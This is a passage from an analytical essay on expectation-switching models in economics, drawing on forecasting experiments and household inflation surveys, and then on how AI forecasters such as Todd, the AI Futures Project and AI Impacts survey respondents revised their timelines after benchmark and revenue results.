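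As an example of one round of switching between two rules, suppose half the people use the strong-trend rule, half use the adaptive rule, and both rules' old scores are zero. The prices in periods 1 to 5 are 50, 52, 53, 54 and 51. The adaptive rule's forecast for period 3 was 50.

| | Strong trend | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for period 4, using prices up to period 2 | 54.6 | 51.3 |
| Squared error when the price is 54 | 0.36 | 7.29 |
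| Score | −0.36 | −7.29 |
| Share among people who reconsider | 94% | 6% |
| Share overall | 54% | 46% |

The strong-trend rule did much better, and nearly everyone who reconsidered chose it, but its overall share rose by only 4 points. Even an infinite intensity of choice would have raised that share by only 5 points, because 90% of people did not reconsider.

In period 5 the trend reverses and the price is 51. The strong-trend rule predicted 54.3 and the adaptive rule 52.4, so their squared errors are 10.89 and 1.97. Each rule's new score is its negative squared error plus 0.7 times its old score, which gives −11.14 for the strong-trend rule and −7.08 for the adaptive rule. Only 16% of those who reconsider choose the strong-trend rule, and its overall share falls back to 51%. Without memory, only 3% of them would have chosen it, so its one good forecast in the previous period still raises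 its share.

### Six people guessing a price

The model was a response to a puzzle in *learning-to-forecast* experiments, in which subjects only make predictions. Hommes (2011) explains in *The heterogeneous expectations hypothesis* that a computer does all the trading, so experimenters can study expectations without also studying how well people trade.

Anufriev and Hommes use 20 sessions of one such experiment at the University of Amsterdam. In each, six people played advisers to large pension funds and forecast an asset's price for 50 periods. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per period, and the interest rate was 5%. In the simplest version, the computer set the price with the formula

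price = (average forecast + 3 + a small random shock) ÷ 1.05

The subjects didn't know this formula, but they knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could have calculated the asset's fundamental value, 3/0.05 = 60. They also knew that higher forecasts led to higher prices. They saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not each other's forecasts.

A perfect forecast earned 50 cents. Pay fell with the square of the error, so a forecast that missed by 3.5 earned 37.5 cents and one that missed by 7 or more earned nothing.

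If everyone had predicted 60, the price would have stayed close to 60. Instead, seven sessions with identical rules produced three different patterns. In two, the price moved slowly towards 60 with almost no oscillation. In two others it swung up and down until the end, and in another two it swung widely at first and then settled. In the seventh, the price was fairly stable until someone who had been forecasting about 55 entered 5.25, probably by mistake, and the price dropped. In six other sessions, the experimenters let people forecast anything up to 1,000 instead of 100, and long bubbles and crashes were typical. In one of these, the price climbed for more than 25 periods to nearly 1,000 and then fell almost to zero.

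Forecasts could stay wrong for so long because participants lost very little of their earnings when they all made the same error. If all six predict 50, the formula gives a price of about 50.5, and everyone earns over 99% of the maximum even though the asset is worth 60. One participant did predict 60 for the first four periods. The others predicted less, so the price was well below 60, and this participant abandoned the correct value and began following the trend.

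Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse (2013), in *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets*, analyse a companion experiment that reversed the feedback in some sessions. Higher forecasts then lowered the price, as they do when farmers who expect a high price plant more. If all six participants forecast 50 in these sessions, the price is 69.5 and nobody earns anything. The price quickly reached 60 and stayed near it in all six reversed sessions, but never settled there in seven sessions with the usual feedback. The switching model accounts for both results with the same set of rules. Which rule does best depends partly on how everyone's forecasts affect the outcome. Adaptive forecasters do best when higher forecasts lower the price, and trend-followers do best when higher forecasts raise it.

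The six forecasts in a session were far apart in the first few periods, but in every session they soon became very close, although participants could not see each other's forecasts. The model reproduces this because its four rules give similar forecasts when they start from the same prices. It is better at explaining why groups behave differently from each other than why people within a group disagree.

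### Does switching improve the fit?

To test the model, Anufriev and Hommes gave it the real prices up to each period and had it predict the next price. They compared its average squared error with the error from assuming that everybody used a single rule. The table has one session of each pattern, plus the session whose bubble reached nearly 1,000.

| Assumption | Steady approach | Lasting swings | Shrinking swings | Large bubble |
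|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone predicts the fundamental value | 10.82 | 9.32 | 301 | 138,314 |
| Everyone is adaptive | 0.04 | 4.61 | 210 | 28,323 |
| Everyone follows the trend weakly | 0.14 | 1.13 | 92 | 8,996 |
| Everyone follows the trend strongly | 0.66 | 0.81 | 91 | 2,909 |
| Everyone uses anchoring | 0.48 | 0.66 | 66 | 16,066 |
| Equal shares of all four rules, no switching | 0.17 | 0.66 | 68 | 7,460 |
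| Switching, usual parameters | 0.11 | 0.29 | 41 | 2,931 |
| Switching, parameters fitted to the session | 0.03 | 0.16 | 35 | 2,815 |

The most useful comparison is between switching and a fixed mixture with equal shares of each rule, because it separates the effect of switching from the effect of having several rules. In the two sessions with swings, the fixed mixture is no better than the best single rule, while letting people switch reduces the error by 56% in one session and 39% in the other. In the other two sessions, a single rule does at least as well as switching with the usual parameters, but the rule differs between the two, and nobody could have known in advance which to pick.

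Fitting the three parameters to each session improves the result, so the version with the usual parameters is the fairer test. Anufriev and Hommes tuned those parameters in simulations of three other sessions. But they took the four rules from estimates of what individual subjects did, including the subjects in the first three columns.

In a stricter test, Anufriev and Hommes fitted the model to 40 periods at a time, predicted the next price, and compared the errors with those of a standard statistical equation that uses the last two prices. In the session with lasting swings, the average squared error was 0.15 for the switching model and 0.56 for the equation. In the session with shrinking swings, the errors were 5.75 and 13.46, respectively. The equation was more accurate in a few of the 20 sessions, and each figure is an average of only seven forecasts.

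This is good evidence that the model beats a simple statistical equation on new data. Anufriev and Hommes claim in the abstract that the model also beats single rules out of sample, but their out-of-sample tables contain no single-rule models. For single rules, the evidence is the one-step comparison above.

### Making people switch in the open

In the learning-to-forecast experiments, subjects typed in a number and economists inferred the rule behind it. In the 2018 experiment, Anufriev and colleagues instead had 80 people in Sydney choose repeatedly between two investments, A and B, which stood for a costly rule that stabilises a market and a cheap one that destabilises it.

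The subjects played in groups of ten, for 40 rounds with one set of payoffs and 40 with another. After each round they saw what both options had paid. The payoffs depended on a hidden number *x*, which stands for how far a price is from its fundamental value:

*x* = 2.1 × share choosing B × previous *x* + a small random shock

payoff of A = *a* + 0.6*x*²

payoff of B = *b* − 0.4*x*²

The cost of A is *b* − *a*, which is how much less A pays when *x* is zero. In the high-cost rounds, *a* was 1 and *b* was 9. In the low-cost rounds, they were 4.95 and 5.05. Four randomly chosen rounds determined each subject's pay, and subjects earned an average of 25 Australian dollars.

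With a high cost, B looks far better at first. But if everyone chooses B, *x* more than doubles each round, and once it passes 2.8, A yields more. Switching to the rule that did better in the last round then works badly if everyone does it. Suppose *x* reaches 4, where A yields 10.6 and B yields 2.6. If the whole group now switches to A, *x* falls to about zero in the next round, so A yields 1 and B would have yielded 9.

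The results partly supported the model. Groups were stable when the cost was low. When it was high, they began with the bubbles and crashes that the model predicts, but these faded over the rounds. Behaviour moved towards a state in which roughly half the group chooses each option and both options pay about the same, though it still fluctuated much more than in the low-cost rounds. Extra sessions with larger groups and more rounds gave the same results.

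Anufriev and colleagues then estimated the intensity of choice from the groups' decisions, along with a *predisposition*, which is a preference for one option that its payoffs can't explain. The intensity was much smaller in the high-cost rounds than in the low-cost rounds. They plot the high-cost estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 and the low-cost estimates on a scale from 0 to 20.

They interpret this as people becoming less sensitive to payoffs when the environment is less stable, which would be sensible given what happens to people who chase the winner. But part of the difference may come from the units. If someone picks the better option 73% of the time, whether it is better by 8 dollars or by 10 cents, the logit formula gives them an intensity of 0.125 in the first case and 10 in the second, although their behaviour is the same.

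The standard model wrongly treats the intensity of choice as a fixed feature of people. In an earlier experiment on choosing between alternatives, reported in *Microfoundations for switching behavior in heterogeneous agent models*, Anufriev, Bao and Tuinstra (2016) found that the intensity "is not universal" and depends on how the returns behave. Researchers therefore can't assume that an estimate from one setting applies to another.

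The 2018 experiment also made switching unusually easy. Subjects could see the exact record of the option they hadn't chosen and could change with one click. A real forecaster who has used the same method for years may not know how well the alternatives have done, and would have to learn one before using it.

### Households and inflation

Branch (2004), in *The Theory of Rationally Heterogeneous Expectations*, looked for switching outside the laboratory, in the University of Michigan's monthly survey of American households. He used 129,950 answers, given between November 1977 and December 1993, to a question about how much prices would rise over the next 12 months. This period includes the high inflation of 1980 and the years after Volcker brought it down.

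Branch assumed that each household used one of three rules:

- The *naive* rule takes the latest month's inflation, at an annual rate, and expects it to continue for a year.
- The *adaptive* rule adds 21.6% of the latest month's inflation to 78.4% of the rule's previous forecast. Branch chose these weights because they gave the smallest squared errors.
- The *multivariate* rule is a statistical model that uses the past 12 months of inflation, unemployment, money growth and short-term interest rates. Its forecasts were the most accurate on average.

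Hardly any households can have calculated forecasts with the third rule themselves, but Branch treats it as a stand-in for any forecast that uses a wide range of economic information.

The survey records what people expect but not how they form their expectations, so Branch had to estimate the share of households using each rule indirectly. He assumed that a household reports its rule's forecast plus a random personal error. Suppose the naive rule gives 9%, the adaptive rule 6% and the multivariate rule 4%, and a household answers 5%. If the personal errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the rules are equally popular, there is a 7% chance that the household used the naive rule and a 46% chance for each of the others. Tens of thousands of answers can show how the shares change, even though a single answer is weak evidence.

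He then assumed that the shares follow the logit formula, with each rule's performance measured by its mean squared error plus a cost. He chose the parameter values that made the actual survey answers most likely. When a rule's squared error rose relative to the others', its share fell. The model also predicted the answers better than models in which everyone used the same rule and other models with a mixture of rules. The multivariate rule was the most popular on average.

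Branch found that households abandoned a forecasting rule only after its errors passed some threshold, and that they favoured certain rules for reasons other than accuracy. Explaining the 2018 experiment also required assuming that people were predisposed towards certain rules.

Branch's model assumes that households judge the rules by comparing each rule's recent forecasts with the latest monthly inflation figures, even though a forecast for the next 12 months can't be checked for a year. He tried different ways of measuring past errors and chose the one that gave the most precise results. So the evidence is that the shares of households using each rule respond to a quick and noisy indicator of accuracy. It doesn't show whether people also respond when the real outcome arrives.

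Branch also estimated the multivariate rule on data from 1947 to 1999, so a household using it in 1978 benefited from twenty years of future data. He reports that the main results hold when he estimates the rule using only past data.

### Choosing the menu

Economists have worried about models like these for decades. Perfect rationality can be modelled in only one way, but a modeller who drops that assumption has any number of rules to choose from and so can fit almost anything. Hommes, one of the approach's main developers, accepts that this "wilderness" of possible rules is a real drawback, especially when different people may use different ones.

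The best reply is to take the rules from somewhere other than the data they are meant to explain, which Anufriev and Hommes partly do. Hommes and the colleagues who ran the original experiment had already estimated a rule for each of 84 subjects. For 63 of them, a simple formula based on the latest price, its latest change and the subject's own last forecast was enough. Anufriev and Hommes picked four typical versions, fixed their coefficients, and left only memory, inertia and the intensity of choice free. The same four rules then worked in the sessions that allowed forecasts up to 1,000, which hadn't contributed to the estimates.

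That answers the objection fairly well for laboratory prices, which have obvious trends and swings, but less well for other subjects. Anufriev and Hommes themselves say that real financial markets would need more sophisticated rules. Nobody observed households using any of Branch's three rules. He replies that the rules represent broad types and that his main results hold when he replaces them with similar ones.

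The switching formula is also a modeling choice. *Diverse Risk Preferences and Heterogeneous Expectations in an Asset Pricing Model* (Gomez and Piccillo, 2019) replaces the logit formula with the assumption that people differ in how much they dislike risk. Suppose one rule has an average score of −4 with a variance of 1, and another has an average of −3 with a variance of 4. Cautious people choose the first because it is steadier, and bolder people choose the second for its higher average. The group therefore uses both rules, without randomness or an intensity of choice. Someone who sees only the share of people using each rule might not be able to tell which account is right.

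### An elusive parameter

The intensity of choice determines whether the model predicts calm or turmoil, yet economists can barely measure it. Anufriev and colleagues list studies of real markets in which the estimate isn't statistically different from zero. In another study, the estimate is 0.9, 1.9 or 6.53, depending on how risk-averse the economists assume investors are. In a study of American macroeconomic data, it ranges from 1.99 to 9.26, depending on one of the forecasting rules. When Anufriev and Hommes fitted their model to single sessions, the best-fitting value ranged from 0.13 to 10, the highest value they tried.

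Some of this variation arises only because the parameter depends on the units. Measuring prices in cents instead of euros makes every squared error 10,000 times larger, so the intensity has to be 10,000 times smaller to give the same shares.

The worked round shows a more basic reason why the intensity is hard to estimate. The strong-trend rule's share rose from 50% to 54.4% with an intensity of 0.4, and would have risen to 55% with an intensity of 10. No realistic set of data could distinguish these. Data help to estimate the intensity only when one rule is somewhat better than the other. If one is clearly better, everyone who reconsiders chooses it at any moderately high intensity, and if the rules do equally well, the intensity makes no difference. Inertia and memory make estimation harder still, because people who respond weakly to errors can produce much the same shares as people who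 respond strongly but rarely.

Whether a group will settle down or keep swinging depends heavily on the parameter, so a wrong value can mislead anyone trying to predict this. Defenders can point out that a wrong value does little harm when predicting the next price, because the fit hardly depends on the parameter.

### Shares can move without anyone switching

A rule whose share stays at 50% for a year could have the same users throughout, or everyone could be changing rules every month. Shares can also change without anyone switching, if new people with a different rule join the group and others leave.

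Branch acknowledges that Brock and Hommes's theory covers only the share of people using each rule, not how any individual switches between rules, and he considers the Michigan survey well suited to it for that reason. But each household answers the survey a second time after six months, which provides some evidence about individuals. Six months isn't long, and two answers per household are too few to identify a rule with much confidence.

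The sticky-information model could also explain the apparent switching. A household that heard a good forecast last year and hasn't updated since could easily look like it uses an adaptive rule. If more people follow the news when inflation is high, the apparent share of households using each rule would change even though everyone was using the same method.

Longer records of individuals do show some switching. Anufriev and Hommes plot the forecasts of several subjects. One repeated the latest price for 24 periods, kept missing the turns in a swinging market, and then began to follow the trend. Another followed the trend strongly from the start, made enormous errors whenever the price turned, and earned little, but changed only in the last four periods. These few cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common either behavior is.

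People may also use two rules at once. Hommes cites surveys in which exchange-rate experts extrapolate recent trends when they forecast up to three months ahead, but expect a return to normal values over six months to a year. If two surveys asked one of these experts about different horizons, the answers might seem to come from different people.

### What the tests have in common

In all these tests, it was easy to find out which rule was doing well. In the laboratory, each session had 50 prices, everybody was predicting the same number, and the answer appeared within minutes. Inflation results take longer to arrive, but the government publishes a figure every month that nearly everyone accepts as the outcome. In Sydney, the screen displayed the score, so the subjects didn't have to work it out.

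The model depends on this kind of feedback because its scores change only when there is an outcome to compare with a forecast. With inertia of 0.9, even if one rule wins every time and everyone who reconsiders adopts it, it takes about seven outcomes for half of the people using other rules to switch. That is about seven months if outcomes arrive monthly, or about seven years if they arrive once a year and people reconsider only then.

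## How AI forecasters have revised after being wrong

People who forecast AGI will not know for years whether they were right, but many of them also forecast exam results, test scores and company revenues, and some of those results are now known. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025, while domain experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores.

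Both groups were badly wrong, but the experts had given the true outcome nearly four times as much probability as the other group had. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to have the better view of AI should have become about 79% confident that the experts did. Settling the question would take a few more results like this.

### Forecasts that have come due

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI later compared their median answers with what happened.

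| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
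| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters underestimated Cybench scores, OSWorld scores and revenue, and overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. Their median FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, but it combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open.

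The forecasters were mostly enthusiasts, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI found that those who expected it later scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters therefore could not have learned from the 2025 results which long-run view to hold.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers the following year as well. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by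 July.

That ranking doesn't hold on every question. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4, and METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The superforecasters also expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, two years sooner than the experts did.

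Forecasters' largest miss may be in mathematics. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't finished checking the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

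*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than has occurred. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, so a development it placed a year ahead would have taken 13 to 17 months. The scenario was based on its authors' single most likely year, which was earlier than their medians. But it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion.

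AI researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks have been both too late and too early. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but 80,000 Hours argues that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Grace and colleagues report that later respondents gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, which implies that they thought the 2016 forecasts were too early.

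### Two scores for one benchmark

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a late-2025 LEAP survey that included forecasts of the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years ahead of that forecast. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, says AI reached 53% by the end of 2025, which seems to conflict with the GPT-5.2 result.

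The two figures are compatible. GPT-5.2 was tested on only 15 problems, so 33% means five problems and 53% would mean eight. The institute treats 33% as a minimum for the final answer, because another model might do better and the benchmark's organisers keep changing the problems. Todd most likely took the higher score from another model or another set of problems.

Luck could account for much of the difference. A system that solves 40% of such problems in the long run would solve five or fewer in about 40% of 15-problem sets, and eight or more in about 21%. The experts' median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. They therefore underestimated progress by either measure, but whether they were off by three problems or six is partly due to chance.

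According to a note under the institute's post, the four best models before GPT-5.2 had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved two more that were new. The best single score therefore rose fivefold, while the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose from three to five. A forecaster who responded only to the best single score would have revised too much.

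### New data, a new parameter or a new rule

After a surprise like this, a forecaster can do at least three things: keep their rule and apply it to the new number, change one of the rule's parameters, or replace the rule.

Suppose a forecaster, Jonas, is predicting when AI will reach a time horizon of 500 hours. In January 2026, the horizon is 2 hours, and he expects it to double every six months. In July, it is measured at 8 hours instead of the 4 he expected.

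| What Jonas does | Date for a 500-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| His forecast in January | End of 2029 |
| Enters the 8-hour measurement | Mid-2029 |
| Also cuts the doubling time to three months | End of 2027 |
| Also assumes each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | September 2027 |

The same surprise moves one forecaster's date by six months if he treats it as a one-off, and by two years if he thinks it shows how fast the time horizon is growing. Either reading is defensible after a single measurement, so forecasters who agree about the news, and even about the rule, can end up further apart after hearing it.

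The 2025 revenue forecasts were too low because of both outdated data and a wrong growth parameter, which need different revisions. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and their median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times as much. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Multiplying that by 3.4 gives $22 billion, so better data would have closed about 40% of the gap between the forecast and the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the gap came from the growth parameter, because revenue grew 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

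A forecaster can also change which event they are predicting. This moves the predicted date without any change in their views about AI, so it shouldn't count as a revision, though the forecaster may not distinguish it from one.

### Cotra's 2022 update

Cotra moved her forecast from 2050 to 2040 partly because she had become more confident in scaling and partly because she had lowered her bar for "transformative", which changed what she was forecasting. The move now looks like it was in the right direction, but none of her changes simply raised her estimate of how fast algorithms improve, the input that later measurements contradicted most.

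Her short-run record is good. She came third among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025. By 2026 she had switched from comparisons with brains to METR's measurements, which is closer to adopting a new rule. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". By "naively", she meant that this was the result of one extrapolation, which needn't be her own forecast.

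### The AI Futures authors in 2025 and 2026

Eli Lifland's medians for AGI, which he treats as roughly the same thing as TED-AI, moved later throughout 2025.

| When | Median | What moved it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the *AI 2027* model gave 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coders |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
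| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |

His April date was already later than the model's because he allowed for the model being wrong, which put superhuman coders in 2030, and then added a year to get to AGI. In July he repaired the rule and added new data, and in November he changed the rule itself.

None of these revisions happened because a predicted date for AGI had arrived. They were also toward longer timelines, even though benchmark results mostly beat expectations that year. The revisions may still have been reasonable, since finding an error in one's own model is a good reason to change a forecast, whatever the benchmark results.

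In 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed direction and moved its dates earlier, at first mainly because it changed its parameter estimates. In its first-quarter update, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", the group shortened its estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, and cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one.

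METR's data are direct evidence about the doubling time, whereas the required horizon is a judgment about what it takes to replace a software engineer. The faster doubling also probably shortened the forecast more than the lower requirement did. In the simple calculation that starts from a 16-hour horizon, if the doubling time falls from seven months to four (illustrative values, not the group's own), the two changes together cut the wait from 5.0 years to 2.3. The faster doubling accounts for 1.7 to 2.1 years of that reduction, depending on which change is made first, and the lower requirement accounts for the remaining 0.5 to 0.9.

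In August the group changed its rule again. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up engineers. The group felt somewhat more confident afterwards, but its dates moved only slightly earlier. Because a forecast can stay nearly the same after a large change in method, dates alone are a poor guide to whether a forecaster has switched rules.

The largest revision came in November, after Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their model, the probability of a speed-up that large by then had been below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group. The speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

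The forecasters kept the model's structure and input ranges, but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Requiring the futures to also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May made the dates later, because it implied slower growth between May and November than most of the remaining futures had.

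This is the standard way to update a probabilistic model after a surprise, but it works only if the model correctly represents what makes its rare futures rare. If AI sped up because of something the model leaves out, the surviving 4% are weak evidence about 2027. Lifland and his coauthors looked for errors in both the parameters and the structure, but couldn't reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. They also ran several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland's own median for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027.

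The data may not be that reliable either. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's work had sped up 2 times in total, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and it thought AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the total were 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times, and the November surprise would mostly disappear. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't narrow the range.

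thezvi makes a different complaint. He thinks the new dates point in the right direction, but that many people were "fixing their failure to update previously", since the companies had been describing their own acceleration for months. If he is right, the size of the jump in November says little about how much anyone learned in November.

### Todd and the two trends

Todd gives the clearest account of a forecaster dropping a rule because it had failed. In early 2025 he saw two trends in AI capabilities, a slower one from before 2024 and a faster one since. He didn't know whether the faster trend would last, and he often put his forecasts about halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and by the end of 2025 he had adopted it for his forecasts.

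He corrected another rule at the same time. He had been treating gains in benchmark scores as if they added up, when early in a benchmark's life they tend to multiply. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who adds two points a year expects 12% four years later, while someone who doubles the score each year expects 64%. (Doubling can't continue much beyond that, since no score can pass 100%.)

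His dated forecasts are consistent with his account. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He later forecast that METR's 80% horizon would be six hours at the end of 2026, when most panellists expected about three, and in October he thought it was on course. That single forecast hasn't resolved yet, so the main evidence that he has become more accurate is his own statement.

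It's also hard to say whether Todd switched rules or kept the same rule and updated on new evidence. Someone who gives each of the two trends a 50% chance and forecasts their probability-weighted average will start halfway between them. If each new quarter's results are three times as likely on the faster trend, then after three quarters the odds favor that trend 27 to 1, and the forecast almost matches it. To an outsider, this would look like switching rules, although the forecaster applied the same rule throughout. Todd's remark that he had also given too little weight to further acceleration suggests that he was considering too few trends, a mistake that averaging them could not have fixed.

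### What happened to the groups

AI Impacts' surveys give the longest series for a whole profession.

| Survey | HLMI, 50% date | Years away | FAOL, 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in 2022, probably because of rounding.)

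For six years, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed, while their date for full automation of labor moved 28 years later. Both dates then moved sharply earlier in the year that ChatGPT came out. But that year researchers moved their forecasts earlier for only 21 of 32 narrower tasks and later for the other 11, and the average task moved one year earlier.

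The one-year shift for tasks and the 13-year shift for HLMI are much closer in proportion than in years, because the tasks were expected much sooner to begin with. If a task was forecast in 2022 to be eight years away, and its date then moved one year earlier, it was six years away in 2023, so the wait had fallen by a quarter. The wait for HLMI fell by about a third.

The survey can't show individuals revising, because AI Impacts draws new respondents each time. If a field of 100 researchers who all expect HLMI in 40 years gained 110 newcomers who all expect it in 20, the median would halve although nobody had changed their mind. A real field doesn't turn over that fast in a year, so some researchers almost certainly did revise between 2022 and 2023. It is unknown how many did, or whether they changed their rules or only their inputs. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication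 venues to six in 2023, but this doesn't seem to explain the change in the median, because respondents from the old and new venues held similar views.

LEAP asked the same panel of experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and spring 2026 how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts on several earlier questions, raised their average by about twice as much.

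Many individual forecasts moved up or down in ways that the averages don't show. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. That is about 40 people against 29. If each of them had been equally likely to move up or down, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five. Everyone had lived through the same nine months of AI news. Some of the 29 may have had good reasons to lower their forecasts, but part of the movement is probably day-to-day instability in people's answers, which a single survey can't detect.

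According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters put AGI about 50 years away in 2020. Their median on what was probably the same question was 2039 by October 2022 and 2031 by December 2024. Most of this shift came before ChatGPT's release, whereas AI Impacts' respondents moved mainly after it. The Metaculus forecasters may have noticed AI progress sooner. But Metaculus keeps its questions fixed while its participants change, so the later forecasters may also have included more people who already expected AGI soon.

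A small team offers a better check because fewer people join or leave. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters, gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, under the same definition. The group expected AGI considerably sooner than it had in 2022.

### Opposite moves in early 2026

In the first half of 2026, the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates earlier, while Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" moved later. If both groups were watching the same progress, one of them seems to have misjudged it.

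Different definitions can explain much of this. An Automated Coder only has to replace human programmers. Metaculus's milestone requires a single system to pass a Turing-style conversation test and tests of language and school mathematics, and to learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. A company has little commercial reason to make its best coding system do all that and announce the result. Forecasters could have become more impressed with AI that spring and still moved the date back because nobody had attempted the tests. METR's new data helped bring the AI Futures dates forward but have little bearing on Metaculus's milestone.

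Some of the shift to a later date may also come from the passage of time alone. Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time between January 2026 and January 2030, which makes the median January 2028. If the milestone hasn't arrived by July 2026 and the forecaster keeps the same end date, the median moves three months later, to April 2028, even without other bad news.

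A change in who is forecasting is harder to rule out. It can't explain the AI Futures dates, which come from the same few authors, but anyone may join a Metaculus question or stop updating their forecast. The proper test would compare the January and June forecasts of people who made both. LEAP's repeat panellists are a rough substitute, and they expected more from AI in the spring than they had the previous summer. A general turn towards scepticism is therefore unlikely, though LEAP asked about AI's impact, and over a longer period.

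### Is AI always twenty years away?

The harshest view of this record is that forecasters don't learn at all. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and argued that predictors tend to expect it 15 to 25 years from when they are writing. They also found that experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and past predictions that had failed.

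AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes errors in the analysis that put the comparison between experts and non-experts in doubt. It finds weak evidence that predictions cluster around 20 years ahead and little evidence that a bias causes this. Apart from very old predictions, old and new ones look fairly similar, which is weak evidence that new information hadn't affected them much.

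Ninety-five predictions are also few for such a claim, since they span decades and people made them for different reasons. The predictions didn't all concern the same event either. Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean AI that processes information on the same principles as people, while Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when machines could do about 80% of human jobs. And a public prediction of AI in 20 years is more likely to be included in a collection than a private belief that it will take 200.

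Recent forecasts don't fit a fixed delay, in which AI always stays about the same number of years away. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18 while only eight years passed. On Metaculus, the wait fell from about 50 years to about six in less than five years. On their own, the 2023 and 2024 surveys, at 24 and 18 years, would have seemed to confirm a fixed delay.

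A forecaster can keep pushing back the date of AGI without ignoring the evidence. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, will always have a median about 20 years away. In Davidson's outside-view model the date recedes faster, because each year without AGI makes the remaining wait a year longer, which moves the date back by two years. It is fair to ask such forecasters whether anything short of AGI would raise their yearly chance. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, where each trial is a year, nothing short of AGI would raise it.

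## Whether expectations models reproduce the spread in AI timelines

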